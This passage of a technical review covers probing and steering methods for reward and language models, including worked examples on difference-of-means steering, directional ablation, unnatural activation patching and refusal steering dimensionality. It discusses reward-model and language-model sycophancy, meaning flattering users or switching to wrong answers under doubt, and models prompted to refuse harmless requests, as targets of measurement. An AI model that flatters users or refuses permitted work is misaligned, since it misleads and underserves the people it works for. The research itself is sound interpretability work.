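A penalty can reduce sycophancy where removal fails, because the two change the reward head differently. If the probe had weights u and took h as its input, subtracting λS would change the head from w to w − λu, which adds a penalty along u even when w·u = 0. Projection would leave w unchanged in that case. Removal largely failed when Fein and colleagues tried it on five other reward models, although they tested whether the models accepted users' wrong answers, not whether they flattered users' taste in poems.

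## What studies of language models show about probes and steering

Researchers have tested probes and steering far more on language models than on reward models, and have argued more about what the tests mean. A language model scores every word in its vocabulary instead of returning one number, so these results don't automatically apply to reward models. But many experiments reduce the output to one number, the score of one answer minus the score of another. Each word's score is the dot product of the final hidden state h with that word's output vector, so the difference is

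(u₁ − u₂)·h,

which is a linear head with weights w = u₁ − u₂. An experiment that intervenes in an earlier layer and measures this difference closely resembles one on a reward model.

The main difference is that w depends on the question. If the agreeable answer is A in one question and B in the next, w changes sign, so a steering vector can't succeed on both by pushing h towards the same letter. A reward model always uses the same w, so a vector added at an early layer can raise every score just by having a component along w. Steering that works on such questions is therefore better evidence that later layers use the vector than steering that works on a reward model.

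### Reading a concept and using it

Between about 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to look for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length in networks' activations (Barez, Wu et al., *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Two criticisms of this work shaped the later debate. One, made by Hewitt and Liang in 2019, was that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. They proposed control tasks, in which each word gets an arbitrary label. If a probe learns the arbitrary labels almost as well as real parts of speech, its accuracy is weak evidence about the representation.

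In 2021, Elazar and colleagues used a method called amnesic probing to test whether models use the information that probes find. The method removes the information that linear probes use to predict a property, then measures how much the model's word predictions change. A probe's accuracy on a property was a poor predictor of how much removing that property changed the model's predictions. Control tasks and amnesic probing both work for reward models with little change. Shuffled labels on contrast pairs can serve as the control task, and the removal test can measure changes in scores instead of word predictions.

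Probes can also detect sycophancy in places where steering is less effective. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a model gives a correct answer, then switches to a wrong one when the user expresses doubt. Linear probes could detect this in the residual stream, the MLPs and the attention steps, but steering along the probe directions worked best in a few attention heads in the middle layers. (An attention step consists of several heads, each of which moves its own information between tokens.) The sycophancy direction overlapped little with directions that other researchers had found for truthfulness.

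Genadi and colleagues compared the 32 attention heads with the most accurate probes in Gemma-3 with the 32 least accurate. The first group attended mainly to the later part of the dialogue, where the user expresses doubt. The researchers suggest that steering works well in heads because heads control the flow of information between tokens. This is plausible, but they selected the heads by probe accuracy, not by steering effect. A probe will detect doubt more easily in a head that attends to it, whether or not steering that head has any effect.

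Reward models also have attention heads and must relate the user's opinion to the response. Fein and colleagues tried to remove sycophancy at the reward head, after all of that processing had happened. Intervening in middle-layer attention heads would be a sensible next experiment, though the relevant heads might differ from those in language models because a reward model scores a finished answer rather than generating one.

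Steering needs controls as much as probing does. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four language models towards taking risks. They measured how the models described themselves in two questionnaires and how the models played two gambling games. They compared each effect with the effects of eight random directions per model and counted it only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average.

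Directions built from descriptions of risk-taking people passed this test in 31 of 40 cases on the questionnaires but in none of 40 on the games. Directions built from the models' own choices in the games showed roughly the reverse pattern. Directions built from instructions such as "Take maximum risks" seemed to affect both. But when Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve shortcut directions for cues such as task wording and large quantities, the instructions kept only 32% of their effect on the games.

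A reward model has one output, so it can't describe itself one way and behave another. The random and shortcut directions are still useful controls, and the result for directions built from the models' own choices is a warning. The researchers built those directions by sorting game situations by how much risk the model took, which is also what they later measured. The median effect was 42 times the random standard deviation, but only 7% of it carried over to the other game. *HARVE*'s fooled pairs have the same weakness, because the paper selected them by the score it later analysed.

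### When the pairs disagree

A steering vector can have the intended effect on average while moving many individual answers the wrong way. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. For each set, Braun computed a difference of means from 250 pairs at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and added it while the model answered 500 other questions. About a third of all answers moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets.

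Steering was more reliable when the individual activation differences pointed in similar directions. Braun measured agreement by the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector, which is the mean of those differences. If every difference has length L and the average cosine is c, the steering vector has length

‖s‖ = cL.

The average is therefore shorter when the differences disagree, and at c = 0.5 it is half as long as a typical difference. Even unrelated differences have a slightly positive agreement, because each one contributes to the average. For n perpendicular differences of equal length, the agreement is 1/√n, or about 0.06 for 250 pairs, which is roughly the value to compare a result with.

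Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly. Noisy pairs could also cause low agreement, so Braun tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, some with instructions or worked examples. None was clearly best, and the same behaviours tended to be hard to steer with all seven. Poor prompts are therefore a less likely explanation, although every version used the same underlying questions.

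The vectors from different prompts performed similarly, even though the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. This is evidence against using the cosine between two directions to measure whether they do the same thing. Some of the vectors came from different tokens (the answer itself or the token before it), where the model performs different computations.

Steering was also more reliable when the two groups of activations were better separated along the steering vector. Braun notes that a linear discriminant separated the groups without overlap even for behaviours that are hard to steer. That result isn't informative, because the discriminant was applied to the same 1,000 activations it had been fitted to, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even with random labels.

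Adding a vector at the reward head changes every score by the same amount, so agreement among the training pairs matters there only for removing the direction. If the training pairs disagree, new pairs will probably differ along the direction by amounts that vary in size or even in sign. In earlier layers, Braun's test applies directly, and a researcher would report both the average slope and the share of responses whose scores move the wrong way.

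### How many directions refusal needs

If steering with one vector is unreliable, using several might work better. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that gives reliable control. Adding these directions must produce the behaviour, removing them must suppress it, and the responses must stay coherent. Using more directions should make little difference.

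One study compared two kinds of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In one, the model refuses a harmful request because of its safety training. In the other, it refuses a harmless request because it was prompted to refuse everything. For each kind, the researchers extracted one, two, three or five directions from 200 contrast pairs.

One direction was enough to control safety refusals, but even five were not enough to control general refusals. Removing those five had little effect on Llama and made Qwen's responses less coherent. The safety directions also did little to suppress general refusals, so the two kinds of refusal depend on at least partly different activations.

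This doesn't show that general refusal occupies more than five dimensions. The safety pairs contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones, while the general pairs contrasted finished refusals with finished helpful answers. Activations at the end of a refusal may represent the text the model has just produced rather than the decision to refuse. If so, adding more directions of the same type wouldn't help. One direction was enough to control safety refusals, but that doesn't mean there is only one, because different extraction methods gave distinct directions with similar control.

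Experiments at the reward head can't measure a concept's steering dimensionality, because removing a whole subspace from h has the same effect on every score as removing one well-chosen direction within it. Removing the subspace lowers the score by (Pw)·h, where P is the matrix that projects onto the subspace. Removing only the unit direction p = Pw/‖Pw‖ lowers the score by (w·p)(p·h), which is also (Pw)·h because w·p = ‖Pw‖. The dimensionality measured at the head is therefore 1 even for a 50-dimensional subspace, or 0 if the subspace is perpendicular to w. Only an experiment in an earlier layer could find a larger number.

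### Circles, curves and cylinders

Some concepts clearly need more than one dimension. The best-known example is the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. Engels and colleagues described this circle and found evidence that models use such circles to answer questions like which day comes two days after Monday.

Steering can appear to work even when a model represents a concept as a circle. Suppose the seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). Adding 0.9 units of the Monday direction to Thursday gives (0, 0.43), which is inside the circle and represents no day. Adding 1.9 units gives (1.00, 0.43), which is closest to Monday. A researcher who tested only the larger amount would see Thursday become Monday and might conclude that the model represents "Monday-ness" along a line.

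Days of the week probably matter little to a reward model's scores, but length could matter and be represented along a curve. Suppose that the first coordinate of h records length and the second records how well the length suits the question. Short answers are at (−1, −1), medium answers, which are the right length, are at (0, 0), and long answers are at (1, −1). With w = (0, 3), they score −3, 0 and −3. The difference between the long and short answers is (2, 0), which is perpendicular to w, so the cosine and the steering slope are both zero, although length changes the score by 3 points. Comparing long answers with medium ones gives (1, −1), with a cosine of −0.71. A researcher would therefore need to test several lengths, not only the extremes, to detect the effect.

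A different proposal, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), keeps one direction per concept but tries to explain why steering varies between prompts. It drops the assumption that independent concepts are at right angles, since they can't all be when there are more concepts than dimensions. For each prompt, the difference between the current activation and one that would express the target concept defines the axis of a cylinder. A steering vector averaged over other prompts has one component along this axis and another perpendicular to it. The perpendicular component can help or hinder the concept, depending on its angle around the axis.

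Gao and colleagues argue that a researcher can estimate the size of the sideways part but can't tell which angles help, because many mixtures of concepts produce the same axis. They tested 100 concepts on Gemma-2B-IT and Llama 2 7B Chat. Shrinking the sideways part made the concept appear only at higher steering strengths, but kept the output coherent for longer. In Gemma, prompts with similar axes did not tend to respond at similar strengths (correlation −0.03).

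These results fit the proposal, but simpler explanations fit them too. Shrinking the sideways part also shortens the whole vector, so the concept may have appeared later because the push was smaller. Helpful and harmful angles don't require a cylinder either. With a linear output, a sideways push of size q at angle φ changes the score by

q‖w_P‖cos(φ − φ₀),

where w_P is the part of w in the plane of the push and φ₀ is its angle. Half of all angles raise the score and half lower it. At a reward head, a researcher can calculate the helpful angles in any given plane from w, and they are the same for every response. In earlier layers the helpful angles can change from one response to the next, but this would happen in almost any nonlinear network.

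### Edits that work by an unnatural route

An intervention can change the output in exactly the expected way without revealing how the network normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with three hidden units. The network turns an input x into h = (x, 0, x) and computes y = w·h with w = (0, 2, 1), so the output equals the input. Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first also contains x but has a weight of zero, and the second has a nonzero weight but is always zero.

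Suppose that x = 1, so h = (1, 0, 1), and that a researcher wants the network to behave as if x were 5. The natural activation for 5 is (5, 0, 5). The researcher copies only its component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 into h. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as intended, even though the third unit hasn't changed. The difference in the first unit, which normally has no effect, has activated the second unit, which is normally inactive.

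This example applies to reward models because the network has a scalar output and a linear last step. The problem arises with removal as well as patching. Removing v changes the weights to (−1, 1, 1), which gives every natural input a score of zero. This happens because the new weight on the first unit cancels the signal from the third, not because v carried the signal. So even when removing a direction closes the score gap on new pairs, the head may have been getting its signal from another direction that varies with it.

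Makelov and colleagues point out that calling one direction in the toy network the "real" one is partly arbitrary, because rotating the hidden layer can swap the directions' roles. The same is true of a reward head considered alone. In a larger network, the architecture makes the question more meaningful. For example, an MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 output dimensions, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions can't affect the rest of the network.

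They found the illusion there using unfinished sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gave something to. The model should complete the sentence with "Mary". They used optimisation to search one MLP for a direction that encoded the order of the names. The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the correct name.

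| What they patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the output | 13.5% |
| A direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, but patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct preference. Removing the part of that direction that can't influence the output eliminated most of its effect. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in a similar test, and other experiments supported its role.

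For reward models, the difference of means is safer than a direction found by optimisation. A coordinate with the same average in both groups can affect the difference of means only through sampling error, but a classifier can give it a large weight, as the linear discriminant did in the earlier two-coordinate example.

Adding the difference of means can still produce activations that never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can mislead. Its example has four inputs and three hidden units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative. The final score is the sum of the hidden units, and a positive score means class A.

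The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and each turns on only the first or second hidden unit. Those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and neither turns on any hidden unit. The difference of means, A minus B, is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B example gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and raises the score from 0 to 0.5, as if the example belonged to class A. But the entire score comes from the third hidden unit, which is inactive on every natural example.

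This can happen in any nonlinear layer of a reward model, but not at the head, which applies the same formula to every vector. Grant and colleagues found that mean-difference patching, sparse autoencoders and an optimisation method all moved real networks' activations away from their natural distribution. Some departures are harmless, so they don't conclude that the results were wrong. At a reward head, for instance, a change perpendicular to w leaves the reward the same. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention departs from natural activations and repeating it in different contexts, since a change that does nothing in one context can alter the output in another.

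With sparse autoencoders, a small change to the procedure removes one source of unnatural activations. SteerRM replaced each activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which mixed the effect of the edit with the effect of reconstruction error. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, describe an edit that keeps the error:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z),

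where D contains the dictionary directions, z the original feature strengths and z′ the edited ones. If the researcher edits nothing, h stays exactly the same. The edited vector may still be unlike any natural one, but the score change no longer includes the damage from reconstruction.

### Comparing directions from different layers

A concept's direction can change from layer to layer even if the network never loses the concept. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the difference between verbose and concise answers at layer 30 is the difference at layer 10 plus whatever the layers in between contributed. For example, if each layer adds a piece 0.3 times as long as the original difference, perpendicular to it and to the earlier pieces, the cosine between the new and original directions is 0.83 after 5 layers and 0.60 after 20, even though the new difference still contains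 all of the original.

For this reason, a low cosine between w and an early-layer direction is weak evidence that the concept doesn't affect the score. To account for the layers in between, let J be the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change at the early layer alters the final hidden state. Adding αv then changes the score by approximately

αw·(Jv) = α(Jᵀw)·v.

To compare a concept direction v in an early layer with the reward direction w at the head, a researcher can map v forward to the head (Jv) or map w back to the early layer (Jᵀw), where J is the Jacobian of the later layers. If those layers only swapped two coordinates, v = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1) would have a cosine of 0, but Jv = (0, 1) would have a cosine of 1 with w. In a real network, J differs between responses, so an average cosine can hide a lot of variation.

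*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Its action head, a nonlinear network, turns the last layer's activations into the next eight movements. The task was to put two mugs on two plates.

They trained linear probes to predict how a sequence of movements would change quantities such as a mug's height. They then steered along the probe's direction, either unchanged or after mapping it back through the action head using the head's derivatives. For comparison, they used a physics simulator to find the direction with the largest immediate effect. The table gives median effects in millimetres over 20 new situations.

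| Quantity to increase | Probe direction alone | Carried through the head | Simulator's direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the robot's hand | +0.4 | +9.8 | +9.5 | +0.6 |
| Height of the white mug | +2.1 | +12.9 | +12.9 | −0.6 |
| Height of the other mug | +5.5 | +11.2 | +11.6 | −1.0 |
| Closeness of the other mug to its plate | +9.2 | +12.2 | +12.4 | −0.2 |

The probe direction alone recovered between 4% and 74% of the simulator direction's effect on these quantities. When it was carried through the head, it recovered nearly all of the effect. Jeong and colleagues conclude that being able to decode a quantity is not the same as being able to control it. The corrected direction is by definition the one that raises the probe's predicted outcome fastest, which makes its success less surprising. Its success shows that the probe's predictions were accurate enough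 to be useful. It does not show that the quantity has one fixed direction, since they recalculated the direction for each situation.

An ordinary reward head needs no such correction beyond the gains of the final normalisation, because its derivative is w for every response. The correction would matter for SparseRM, whose scoring network has a nonlinear hidden layer, and for any direction from an earlier layer. But propagating w back to an earlier layer gives the direction that raises the reward fastest, which may not correspond to any concept. That direction helps measure how strongly a verbosity direction affects the score, but it can't replace contrast pairs for finding the verbosity direction.

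### Is approximate linearity enough?

Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering needs only roughly linear structure, and that this structure can be local. This gives researchers who use steering to control models a reasonable reply to many of these objections. Ostermann and colleagues also accept that relaxing the linearity requirement too far would make some claims about representation empty, because a sufficiently flexible nonlinear mapping can match a network to almost any proposed algorithm.

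A simple vector can work well for controlling a model's output. In one comparison that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in a chosen language. A difference-of-means vector scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while a version built from sparse-autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the autoencoder. Braun's results suggest checking individual answers too, since many can move the wrong way even when the average is good.

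The reply doesn't justify inferring a representation from successful control. Steering at a reward head changes the score even when the direction is random. In earlier layers, steering can succeed through a pathway that the model never uses when it scores natural responses.

An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a network may use a feature and still behave normally after a researcher removes it, because another pathway carries the same information. For example, a reward model may have been using a verbosity direction at layer 12 even if removing that direction leaves its scores unchanged. Removing the same information from several layers at once would help distinguish a redundant feature from an unused one, provided that the edited activations stay close to natural ones.
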